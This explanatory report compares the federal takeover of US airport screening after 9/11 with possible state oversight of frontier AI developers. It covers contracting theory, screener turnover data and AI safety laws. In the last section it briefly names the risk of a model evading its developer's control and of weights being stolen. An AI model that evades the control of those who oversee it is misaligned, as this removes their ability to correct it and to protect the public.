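# Taking delegated functions back into government after a crisis: US airport security after 9/11 and the oversight of AI developers

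## What reintegration means and why airport security became its example

In public administration, reintegration means gathering back into government the functions and expertise that earlier reforms had split up or contracted out. The British political scientists Patrick Dunleavy and Helen Margetts, with Simon Bastow and Jane Tinkler, gave the word this sense in *New public management is dead. Long live digital-era governance* (2006, first published online in 2005).

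Their leading example is American airport security. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, private firms searched passengers under contract to the airlines. Screening was then a delegated function, meaning a task that the state is responsible for or requires by law, but that a private body carries out. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act (ATSA) of 19 November 2001 made screening a federal task and created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to run and regulate it.

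### New public management and the claim that it had stalled

The reforms Dunleavy and Margetts had in mind are known as new public management (NPM), a term the political scientist Christopher Hood proposed in the early 1990s. In *ポスト官僚制か，ポスト NPM か？*, a Japanese survey of theories of administration, Nagato (2010) explains that NPM holds roughly that government should hand to private firms whatever it need not do itself. It should run the rest under conditions as close to a market as possible, using methods borrowed from business.

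Dunleavy and colleagues group the movement's measures under three themes. Disaggregation means breaking up large public bodies, for example by separating the office that buys a service from the one that provides it, or by turning parts of a ministry into agencies with their own managers. Competition means making providers compete for work or users through contracting out, vouchers, or "market testing", in which an in-house team must bid against outside firms. Incentivization means relying on money to motivate people and organizations, for example through short-term performance pay or private finance for public buildings.

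An ordinary outsourcing deal uses all three. A ministry that wants to contract out its computing first separates buying the service from providing it, then invites bids, then writes a contract that pays the winner more for hitting targets. The contract is the weak point because nobody can specify in advance everything that matters about a service. A contractor under pressure on price can therefore cut costs in ways that lower quality without breaching the contract, which is called quality shading.

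Dunleavy and colleagues argued that by the early 2000s NPM had largely stalled or been reversed in the countries that had led it, although governments that adopted it late were still working through the changes. As Nagato explains their diagnosis, reorganizing the state does only a little to solve social problems directly. Much of its effect comes from changing how complex institutions and policies are, and how well citizens can deal with public matters themselves. NPM made both worse, because a public sector split into many agencies and contracts is harder for outsiders to understand and use.

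Many scholars accept the criticism of NPM but doubt that it is dead. Hood and Guy Peters had already described, in 2004, how reforms meant to free managers from procedure produced a great deal of new procedure for measuring results. They considered this typical of administrative reform and saw no new era coming. Cho (2023), in *Bibliometric analysis of academic papers citing Dunleavy et al.’s (2006)*, reviewed the literature citing the article and found mostly disagreement with the idea that one wave of reform replaces another. In this literature, reform ideas supplement each other, and NPM remains a major toolkit.

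If NPM was in retreat, the federal takeover of airport screening was part of a trend and others should follow; otherwise, it was an exception that needs its own explanation. Verkuil (2009), a law professor, leaned towards seeing it as an exception. His case study of transportation security follows a chapter on contractors doing work that officials should perform themselves, and he introduced it as a reminder that work sometimes moves from contractors back to government.

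### Digital-era governance and the eight parts of reintegration

Dunleavy and colleagues expected the replacement to be digital-era governance, which also has three themes: reintegration, needs-based holism and digitization. Needs-based holism means organizing services around all the needs of a group of people, with a single point of contact and a rule that officials ask for each piece of information only once. Digitization means doing the work itself electronically, with a clerk needed for as few steps as possible, and letting citizens see the files that concern them.

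Reintegration in turn has eight components. George James Consulting's *Digital-era governance opportunities* explains each of them, and in short they are:

- Rollback of agencification: merging separate agencies back into departments, or abolishing them.
- Joined-up governance: bringing together large central departments whose work belongs together.
- Re-governmentalization: taking back into the public sector work that had gone to private firms.
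- Reinstating central processes: doing once, at the centre, what many bodies had each been doing for themselves, such as personnel management.
- Radically squeezing production costs: making processes much cheaper, usually by employing fewer officials, and moving resources to the front line.
- Re-engineering back-office functions: redesigning and standardizing support work that each agency had built to its own pattern.
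- Procurement concentration and specialization: rebuilding expert teams that buy on behalf of many bodies at once.
- Network simplification: thinning out the layers of managers and regulators around a single field of policy.

Most of this list concerns arrangements inside government. Only re-governmentalization, by definition, moves work from the private sector into government, and concentrated procurement depends on the state continuing to buy from firms. A government could carry out most of the program and still contract out as much as before.

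The article was also partly a forecast. Digital-era governance had grown out of piecemeal reactions to NPM. According to Nagato, proponents of digital-era governance conceded that many of its elements were still only potential, that other futures were possible, and that the same technology could be used to surveil and manipulate citizens.

### What the theory says about airport security

Re-governmentalization occurs when public employees take over work that private firms had been doing because the state delegated it to them or required it of them. A merger of two public agencies does not qualify, because both were already public, and neither does a tougher contract with the same firm. The state also does not have to buy the firms. The United States took over airport screening and hired its own workforce without acquiring the companies that had held the contracts.

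Dunleavy and colleagues cite private airport screening in the years before the 11 September attacks as an example of quality shading, in which contractors economize on the quality of their work. Airport security is also their leading case of re-governmentalization, because the federal government took over the work of security staff from private contractors after the attacks.

Both mentions are brief illustrations in an article about the general direction of public management. The article does not compare what screeners detected before and after the takeover, or what the two systems cost, so it does not establish whether contractors skimped on quality or whether federal employees did better. For the security background, it cites a 2002 chapter by Donald Moynihan and Alasdair Roberts.

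Dunleavy and colleagues attribute reintegration to the slow accumulation of fragmentation and complexity under NPM, together with technology that makes joined-up administration easier. They describe the airport takeover as a case that followed a crisis. Read together, the two mentions suggest a sequence in which delegated work deteriorates, a disaster exposes it, and the state takes over. But they do not claim that crises cause reintegration, and their theory does not predict that the next crisis will have the same result.

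Evidence from the time suggests that the attacks raised the question of whether the government should take over airport screening but did not settle it. Light (2001) wrote *Why Rely on Low-Bid Airport Safety?* eight weeks after the attacks, when the House and Senate disagreed over who should fill 28,000 screening jobs. The Senate wanted federal employees, while the House and President Bush wanted private contractors, and Bush was lobbying hard against a new federal workforce.

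One explanation for the outcome is that the public had come to trust government more. An account from the period, published by Business of Government, describes the screening debate as an early test of whether rising trust would affect policy. It reports that Congress overrode Republican opposition and required public employees "at least in the short run". The failure of contractors is another explanation, and the two are hard to separate in a single case.

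Verkuil's study covers ports as well as airports. He observed that port security remained a problem even though no catastrophe had yet occurred there. The comparison shows that a known weakness can persist for years without a shock, but not that a shock would have led the government to take over the ports.

### How the later papers changed the idea

The financial crisis of 2008 looked like a good test of Dunleavy and Margetts's theory, because governments short of money might have been expected to return to contracting out. In *The second wave of digital era governance*, Dunleavy and Margetts (2010) dated the dominance of NPM to 1980–2002 and reported that it had not revived despite the pressure on public spending, while reintegration had grown in importance. They developed the argument in a journal article, *The second wave of digital-era governance* (2013), where they called their model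 a "quasi-paradigm", though some other scholars have since called it a "paradigm".

In this second wave, governments brought back expertise rather than a service like airport screening. In *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) recall that British departments faced cuts of 20 to 40 percent in running costs after 2010 and moved services online to save money. In the same period, the UK's Government Digital Service and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency led a shift towards "re-governmentalising" digital policy skills that earlier governments had outsourced. The state recovered some of the expertise it needed to decide what to build and buy, while firms continued to supply much of the technology.

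The 2023 paper extends reintegration to the question of where a state should keep its scarce specialists in data science and AI. Dunleavy and Margetts expect pressure towards an "intelligent centre" with "devolved delivery", in which analytical capacity sits at the top of a policy sector and local bodies provide the service. They also argue that as more industries become digital marketplaces that run on AI, separate regulators need common rules and have to pool their few experts. Reintegration here means combining public capacity across departments and doesn't involve taking over a private workforce.

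Margetts and Dunleavy (2024), in *The political economy of digital government*, studied the contractors, using documents and interviews with more than 45 officials, technology leaders and politicians in the United States, Australia and the UK. They found that from the 1980s these governments handed their computing to systems integrators, large contractors that design and run custom-built systems. Agencies lost so much expertise that many could no longer act as an "intelligent customer", able to judge what they were buying. The biggest British deal, a £10 billion contract that the tax authority signed with Capgemini and Fujitsu in 2004, accounted for 84 percent of the authority's technology spending and eventually ran for 18 years. At the British social security department, which depended on such contractors and whose officials also lacked interest, only 0.5 percent of interactions with the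 public were online by 2009, although more than half of its clients had broadband.

Governments' efforts to escape this dependence after crises also brought in a new set of suppliers. Acute policy failures in the United States and the UK exposed how little digital competence their governments had, and politicians responded by calling in experts and working methods from Silicon Valley. Public capability improved, but the platform companies also gained a stronger position, and governments now use their cloud services and AI tools alongside the old integrators' systems. Margetts and Dunleavy describe the result as governments "co-dependent on two sets of commercial actors".

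Dependence on this scale was not inevitable. Margetts and Dunleavy point out that European countries had kept their contracts small, and that American procurement law preserved far more competition than British practice did. Nicholls concluded in an Oxford thesis, based on a dataset of the whole UK government web, that the experience of British local government does not support the wider theory of digital-era governance. That finding concerns councils' online services, so it weakens the general theory but has less bearing on airport screening.

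### Four ways for a state to be involved

"Taking a function back" can mean that a state does the work with its own employees, sets rules for private firms that do it, owns the firm that does it, or pays contractors and supervises them closely. Much confusion comes from treating these arrangements as the same.

| Form | Who employs the workers | How the state exercises control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
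| State provision | The government | It directs its own staff | TSA screeners after ATSA |
| State regulation | A private firm | It sets rules and penalizes breaches | Airline-hired screeners before the attacks |
| State ownership | A company that the state owns | It holds the shares and can appoint the board | Royal Bank of Scotland after its rescue |
| State purchase from supervised contractors | A private firm | It writes the contract, pays the bill and oversees the work | Private screeners under TSA |

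Ownership is the form of reintegration that governments have been most reluctant to use. Crooked Timber's *Privatization as state transformation* (2016) describes a wave of privatization, beginning in the 1980s, in which states came to avoid owning large firms directly and relied on regulation instead. When the British government took over the Royal Bank of Scotland to prevent its collapse, it aimed to return the bank to profit and to private hands as soon as possible. Nationalization transfers a company's ownership to the state, which Congress did not do in 2001, so the takeover of airport security is weak evidence that a government would be willing to nationalize a company. The case of Railtrack, the British rail infrastructure company whose network passed to a not-for-profit body in 2002, is closer to nationalization.

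Provision and supervised purchase can look alike. ATSA set up a pilot with private screeners at five airports and allowed other airports to request private screeners from November 2004. The Congressional Research Service reported concerns that the pilot's design was too similar to federal screening for a valid comparison. If the state sets the procedures and oversees the work, a contractor's employee may differ little from a federal one. The labels do not make the distinction clearer, since *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program* discusses the later version of this arrangement, the Screening Partnership Program, both as a partnership and in terms of privatization.

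Governments have the same four options for AI developers, the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after its release. A state could employ its own evaluators without owning a developer, much as the United States hired screeners without buying an airline. Taking over development would be a far larger undertaking, because the state would have to acquire or reproduce the staff, computers and know-how that produce the models, and it could well involve nationalization. The airport case might therefore be a reasonable guide to taking over evaluation but a poor guide to taking over development. Its relevance to either also depends on whether AI developers perform a delegated function at all, as airport screeners plainly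 did.

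## How private airport screening declined under delegation, 1973 to 2001

Private companies searched American air travellers for almost three decades because the federal government made airlines responsible for arranging the searches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, made the searches universal in January 1973. By 2000 the FAA conceded that screeners were not finding dangerous objects reliably enough, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

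### Airlines did the searching from the start

Screening began as a voluntary program in October 1969. That year hijackers tried to seize 40 aircraft in the United States and succeeded 33 times, according to *The Government's Response to Hijacking* (Davis, 1973), an account by an assistant secretary of transportation. Airline staff looked for passengers who fitted a profile of likely hijackers, and in February 1972 the FAA made this screening compulsory. Hijackers succeeded in only 10 of 31 attempts in 1972, but two hijackings that autumn were unusually violent. In Houston, four fugitives shot an airline employee dead on their way to the aircraft. Twelve days later, three other hijackers took over a jet in Birmingham, Alabama, held it for 29 hours and shot the copilot.

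The FAA responded with an emergency rule on 5 December 1972. Krogh (1973), in *Statement of Under Secretary Egil Krogh, Jr*, explained the rule to a House subcommittee for the Department of Transportation. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to inspect every carry-on bag and check every passenger with a metal detector or, where they had no detector, search passengers with their consent. They could use their own employees or hire people to do this. Airports had to station an armed officer at the boarding gates. This requirement took effect on 16 February, after the airport operators failed to block it in court.

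Federal officers played a small part in early airport screening, but no federal workforce ran the checkpoints. When New Orleans became the first American airport to screen all departing passengers, in July 1970, airline staff made the first check and US marshals handled the cases they could not resolve (Smithsonian Magazine, 2010). The armed sky marshals who rode on some flights also kept watch on the ground in plain clothes, according to Time. In February 1973, about 20 airports were temporarily borrowing federal personnel to meet the rule on armed officers.

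In 1972 the Senate tried to create a federal security force at airports through a bill, S. 2280. A committee held hearings on it between March and August, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Anti-Hijacking Act of 1971* (1972). The full Senate passed the bill with the force included, over the Nixon administration's objections. The responsible House committee sided with the administration, and the bill died in conference between the two chambers. Senators revived the plan as S. 39, which passed the Senate 89 to 0 on 21 February 1973, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 21*.

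This force would have consisted of federal law enforcement officers, and its supporters wanted them to stand behind the checkpoint. Davis noted that the bill's clause on screening closely resembled the FAA rules already in force, under which airlines did the screening. So even if the Senate had won, airlines would probably have kept hiring the screeners.

Krogh told the House that a new federal police arm would set a dangerous precedent and that an airport had no better claim to one than a bus depot. He also argued that passengers should pay for security through their fares, as they paid for maintenance and pilots' wages. Davis added that full-time federal officers would be wasted at small airports. Some 87 airports handled about 90 percent of passengers, while around 200 boarded only about 50 people a day. Supporters of the force answered that the government was abdicating its responsibility.

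The administration prevailed in August 1974, when the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 93-366* (1974). The law required screening by "employees or agents of the air carrier" and made airports supply the police. An airport could use federal officers only if the FAA found too few qualified state, local or private ones, and the airport had to reimburse the cost.

"Reintegration" is therefore an inexact term for Dunleavy and Margetts's leading example, because the federal government had never done the screening itself before Congress made it a federal task in November 2001. Private screening also predates new public management, which those scholars date from about 1980. Its defenders in 1973 appealed to federalism and to the principle that users should pay. Screening still counts as a delegated function because the law required it. In 2001 the government took direct charge, for the first time,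 of a duty it had created and assigned to others.

### Four layers between the rule and the checkpoint

The arrangement had four layers by 2000. The FAA set minimum standards. Each airline needed an FAA-approved security program, and all of them adopted a standard one that the agency had developed in consultation with the industry. Most airlines hired security companies, which hired the screeners. GAO counted almost 100 companies and about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than 2 million people a day. The Congressional Research Service gives a figure of 66 companies for 1999 and adds that many of their contracts ran from month to month.

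Penalties for poor screening fell on the airlines rather than the security companies they hired. FAA agents posed as passengers and tried to carry test objects through checkpoints, and the agency could fine an airline up to $11,000 if a screener missed a standard object. The FAA did not certify the security companies, so it could not bar a bad one by withdrawing its certificate. The fines gave airlines some reason to press their contractors for better work, but a fine of that size was small compared with the cost of raising wages across a large airport for a year.

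GAO documented very low pay among American screeners, which is what one would expect if price decided most screening contracts. It also reported the view of foreign government and airport officials that competition to be the low bidder held down these wages, but it published no bids or contract prices that would confirm this. The claim that airlines simply hired the cheapest firms is often repeated with more confidence than this evidence supports.

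Splitting one airport among several screening companies also hindered training. Kennedy airport in New York and Los Angeles International could each have four or five companies, working for different airlines. The FAA installed computers to train screeners to read X-ray images, but at some airports the computers were underused because they were in one company's area and its competitors would not send their staff there. GAO reported this problem in April 1998 and found it again two years later.

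### Pay, turnover and missed test objects

Screeners at some large airports started at the federal minimum wage of $5.15 an hour, and at many of the nation's largest airports some companies paid a starting wage of $6 or less. At one airport that GAO visited, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while workers at a fast-food restaurant in the same building started at $7. The FAA and the industry blamed the rapid turnover on low pay, limited benefits and daily stress.

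Screener turnover averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports between May 1998 and April 1999, which means that more people left in a year than there were jobs. At one airport, the companies trained 993 screeners over roughly a year, and only 142 were still employed at the end of it. An earlier study found that about 90 percent of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

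Annual turnover varied widely around the average, from 416 percent in St. Louis and 375 percent in Atlanta to 53 percent at Kennedy, 47 percent at Reagan National in Washington and 37 percent in Honolulu. All these airports operated under the same law and the same division of duties, so delegation alone cannot explain the worst figures. Local wages and other jobs nearby may account for much of the difference, although GAO did not test this.

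In 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the test objects that FAA agents hid in carry-on bags, a rate the agency and the airlines called "significant and alarming" at the time. In 1987 they missed about 20 percent. The public series ends in 1987 because the FAA treated its results as sensitive security information from 1997, and GAO put the figures for the 1990s in a separate report with limited distribution.

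Two published numbers nine years apart are weak evidence of a steady decline. It seems fairer to say that screening was weak early on, that its staffing deteriorated, and that successive governments knew. An FAA and industry task force had already blamed turnover, low pay and poor training in 1979, only six years after compulsory screening began. Turnover then got worse. Some airports had rates of about 100 percent a year in 1987, and by 1994 some were replacing the equivalent of their whole workforce in ten months.

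The FAA's own measure of progress hid some of the decline. For fiscal year 1999 the agency reported that it had almost met its goal for detecting dangerous objects in carry-on bags, but GAO showed that detection had fallen both for standard test objects, such as guns, and for simulated bombs, which are harder to spot. The FAA had combined the results for the two kinds, and in 1999 its agents used proportionally more of the easier standard objects.

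A combined detection rate can rise even when screeners get worse at finding both guns and bombs. The real rates are secret, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose screeners find 80 percent of guns and 40 percent of bombs, and half of all tests use each. The combined rate is 60 percent. The next year they find only 75 percent of guns and 35 percent of bombs, but four in five tests use guns, so the combined rate rises to 67 percent. GAO asked for separate goals. The FAA refused, saying that its parent department tried to limit the number of goals it reported.

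The FAA and the airlines also had a defensible reason for complacency. Hijackers seized 134 domestic flights between 1961 and 1972, but by the 1990s hijacking had almost disappeared from the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, they took this as proof that screening deterred hijackers, and after a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, they worried mainly about explosives. Screeners also found nearly 23,000 firearms in the 1990s. But the yearly count fell from 2,853 in 1990 to 1,570 in 1999, and these figures don't show whether fewer people carried guns or screeners missed more of them.

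### The certification rule and the Argenbright case

GAO recommended performance standards for screeners in 1987. Congress ordered the FAA to certify screening companies in 1996, after the crash of TWA flight 800 revived concern about security, and a White House commission also recommended certification in 1997. Under the FAA's plan, a company would have to meet a detection standard to earn and keep its certificate, and its screeners would have to pass tests. The agency expected companies to raise pay and improve training once their business depended on results.

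To measure results under the plan, the FAA chose a system that projects images of guns and bombs onto the X-ray screen during ordinary work and records whether the screener reacts. The FAA had meant to start installing 284 units at 19 large airports in April 1998, but hardware and software problems delayed the work, and by March 2000 it had 30 machines on trial at six airports. The certification rule was delayed along with the equipment, from March 1999 to May 2001, with the first certificates due in 2002, and the FAA was still writing the rule on 11 September 2001.

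Congress had also asked in 1996 whether airlines should keep responsibility for screening. The FAA considered moving it to the airports or the federal government, but concluded in 1999 that it should change nothing without a consensus in the industry. Airport operators had firmly opposed taking over. According to the Congressional Research Service, their representative argued in 1996 that an airline controlled every step of a passenger's check-in, and that each extra hand-off to another body would create a new chance for error.

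In 2000 Argenbright Security, one of the largest screening contractors, pleaded guilty to federal charges over its work at Philadelphia's airport. It had employed screeners there without the required background checks and training and had falsified the records. The company paid more than $1 million and went on probation. By the time Congress debated federal screening in late 2001, two companies were under scrutiny for alleged violations of federal law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aviation Security Screeners, United States*. The Transportation Department had found that one company had skipped background checks and hired people with criminal records.

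Fraud of this kind differs from quality shading because it is illegal. A company that paid $5.15 an hour and gave each recruit the required 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job obeyed the rules, even if most of its recruits left within months. Better enforcement could have dealt with Argenbright's fraud, but legal, inadequate screening needed stricter rules, better pay or a different provider.

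### Why a contractor cuts too much

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, the economists Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) set out a general explanation of legal but inadequate service. They asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should pay a contractor, and applied their answer mainly to prisons. Their model depends on who has the right to decide matters that the contract leaves open. A private contractor has that right over its own operation, whereas under public provision the government keeps it.

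A manager runs the service and makes two kinds of effort. Cost-cutting effort, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Innovation, i, improves the service by β(i), after allowing for any extra cost. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. Compared with the basic service, society gains:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

The government and the manager can both observe these efforts and effects, but neither could prove them to a court, so no enforceable contract can specify them. If a contract could, the manager would increase each kind of effort until the last unit added as much as it cost. If c′ is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ are defined likewise, the ideal levels of effort satisfy c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

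A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss of quality. It gets nothing for an improvement, however, until the government agrees to pay, and the model assumes that the two sides split that gain equally. The contractor therefore maximizes c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives:

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The first condition no longer includes the harm b, so the contractor cuts costs too far. The contractor also innovates too little, because it receives only half the benefit.

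A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so the harm to quality enters the bargaining. But the government can also replace the manager and still enjoy part of what the manager's ideas are worth. Hart and colleagues write λ for the part it would lose by doing so. The two sides bargain over that part and split it, which leaves the manager with a share of λ/2. The manager maximizes (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, so:

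(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The public manager does not cut costs recklessly but has little reason to save money or improve anything, so both efforts are too low. Innovation is weaker than under a contractor unless the government cannot do without this particular manager (λ = 1).

It follows that a contractor is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Contracting out is better when cost-cutting does little harm, as with refuse collection. It is better for government to provide the service itself when the harm is nearly as large as the saving and either innovation matters little or public managers have about as strong an incentive to innovate as a contractor does.

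To illustrate the trade-off, let c = 4√e and β = 4√i, and let λ = 0.5, so that a public manager keeps a quarter of any gain. The contractor's conditions become 2/√e = 1 and 1/√i = 1, which give e = 4 and i = 1 no matter how much harm the cuts do. The public manager chooses i = 0.25, and chooses a smaller e the more harm the cuts do.

| Harm to quality | Provider | e | i | Saving c | Harm b | Innovation β | Net gain |
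|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| b = 2√e | Public | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| b = 3.9√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| b = 3.9√e | Public | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.75 |

The contractor is the better choice when each dollar saved lowers the value of quality by 50 cents. When the loss is 97.5 cents, the contractor leaves society worse off than the basic service would, and public provision is much better. Public provision becomes the better choice at about b = 2.5√e, or a loss of roughly 63 cents for each dollar saved. Both arrangements fall well short of the ideal, which would yield 5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

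Hart and colleagues assume that each further unit of cost-cutting does at least as much harm as the one before, but the square root in this example makes each unit do less harm than the last. The answers still hold because c − b rises at a falling rate, so each condition gives a single best choice.

A more serious limit is that the paper excludes cuts that do more harm than they save, though it notes that such cases are possible and easy to analyze. Airport security could well be one of them, since saving a few dollars an hour on wages might contribute to the loss of an aircraft. If the harm is b = 5√e, the contractor in the example still chooses e = 4, and the net result falls to −3. Under the public manager, who makes no cuts, the gain stays at 1.75.

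### How well the model fits airports

In the model, a government that cares about quality buys the service directly. At airports, the buyer was an airline, which paid for screening but received only a small share of the benefit that good screening brought to the public. Hart and colleagues suggest that the model can still apply, because a regulation can be read as an incomplete contract. On that reading, the airline is the private provider and the FAA's rules are its contract. Paying screeners less than fast-food workers is a clear case of cost-cutting effort, since it saved money, hurt detection and broke no rule.

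Innovation probably mattered little at this level, because the FAA was developing the new training and testing systems. That brings screening close to the conditions under which public provision is better in the model. Competition among almost 100 companies did not change this, because competition protects quality only if customers can judge what they are getting, and a passenger cannot know that a screener missed a gun in somebody else's bag.

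But the model allows for remedies other than a federal workforce. Hart and colleagues recommend private suppliers for weapons, where quality matters enormously, because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. How well screeners detect test objects can also be measured. A certification rule with a required detection rate would have added to the contract much of what the FAA had left out and given companies a reason to pay screeners enough to stay. The FAA had been working towards such a rule for almost five years when the attacks came, so the United States never learned whether well-regulated contractors could have done the job. Several European governments already used private screeners under closer public control, with much lower turnover.

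### Who failed on 11 September

At the time of the 9/11 attacks, passengers could carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, according to the 2004 final report of the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks. FAA rules did not expressly forbid these knives, and the checkpoint guide that the airlines had developed with the agency explicitly allowed them. A screener who found one and followed the guide would have handed it back. These rules complicate the usual story, in which underpaid private guards let armed hijackers through and the government took over their work.

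The FAA allowed small knives deliberately. It had considered banning all knives in 1993 but decided against it, because small blades were hard to detect and a more sensitive search would have meant more false alarms and longer queues. Other security measures rested on similar assumptions about the threat. Crews learned to cooperate with hijackers, who were expected to want a ransom or a flight to somewhere else. When the government's profiling system selected a passenger, only that person's checked luggage received extra screening.

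Some evidence still points to failures by the contractors. At Dulles airport near Washington, where Argenbright ran the checkpoint, security cameras filmed some of the hijackers setting off metal detectors. Screeners checked them with hand-held wands and let them go without establishing what had caused the alarm. An expert who viewed the footage for the Commission judged the screeners' work marginal at best. On American Airlines flight 11, a flight attendant reported by telephone that someone had sprayed something like mace. Screeners elsewhere had been confiscating mace and pepper spray for years, so if she was right, a forbidden item had probably passed through a checkpoint in Boston, where annual screener turnover had recently been 207 percent.

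The FAA's rule allowing short knives was enough by itself to let the hijackers' knives aboard, but screening was weak enough that a ban might not have kept them all off. As a rough calculation, suppose the FAA had banned short knives and screeners had missed them as often as they missed test objects in 1987, one time in five. If a team of five hijackers had carried one knife each, screeners would on average have found four, but the chance of at least one getting through would still have been about two in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The true figure would probably have been higher, because a small blade is harder to find than a gun.

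Replacing private screeners with federal officers without changing the rule would have achieved even less, because officers following the same guide would also have returned the knives. The FAA banned knives of every length within days of the attacks, while private companies were still running the checkpoints.

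## Whether AI developers perform functions the state delegated

AI developers perform four tasks that bear on public safety: training frontier models, deciding when to release them, testing them for dangerous abilities, and guarding them against theft or escape. Airport screening was a delegated function because the law required airlines to do it. Of the four tasks, testing is the closest to a delegated function, and training hardly resembles one.

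### Who does what in late 2026

Most of the legal duties come from three laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. US federal arrangements, including the White House accord of September 2026, are voluntary.

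| Task | Who does it | Legal duty | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | No duty to train. The EU requires notice of the most advanced models; New York will require a disclosure statement | No American or European government has trained a frontier model or assigned the task |
| Release | Developers | Publish a risk summary by the day of release (California; New York from 2027) | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model; US intervention is occasional |
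| Safety evaluation | Developers, with some outside testers | Assess severe risks (California and the EU; New York from 2027) | Government institutes test some models by agreement |
| Security | Developers | Describe and follow security practices (California; New York from 2027); protect the model (EU) | No government guarded these models before the developers did |

Developers began training these models on their own initiative. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules, only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to keep building more advanced models. California has taken a small step towards public capacity with SB 53, which also set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

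The developer also decides whether to release a model. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials veto a model because they consider it dangerous. The federal government has intervened at least once, on 12 June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

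*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had gone further, proposing that regulators approve some training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches, and authorize the release of high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. This would be a new function for the state, which has never had such power over release.

Protecting models from theft is harder to classify. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a thief who copies them has the model. Belfield noted that in September 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. He expected companies to need help from their own country's security agencies to stop a foreign state. Defence against foreign spies is a traditional duty of government,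 so a developer may be doing part of the state's job, even though it is mainly protecting its own property.

### Laws that leave developers to test themselves

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that its model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts only certain kinds of incident:

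- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law requires the developer's framework to describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

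New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's wording but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts. Unlike an applicant for a safety licence, the developer does not have to show that the model is safe.

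Both states considered requiring outside testing or audits and dropped the idea. California's legislators added a requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York removed its audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest developer that the main duties cover.

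The EU regulates more models, because its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Act lets providers evaluate the models themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, calls for outside evaluators, but a company does not need them if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find suitable experts.

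If the European Commission distrusts the results, it has stronger powers than the American states. It can demand access to a model to run its own evaluations, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). However, the Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions, and its AI Office may be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

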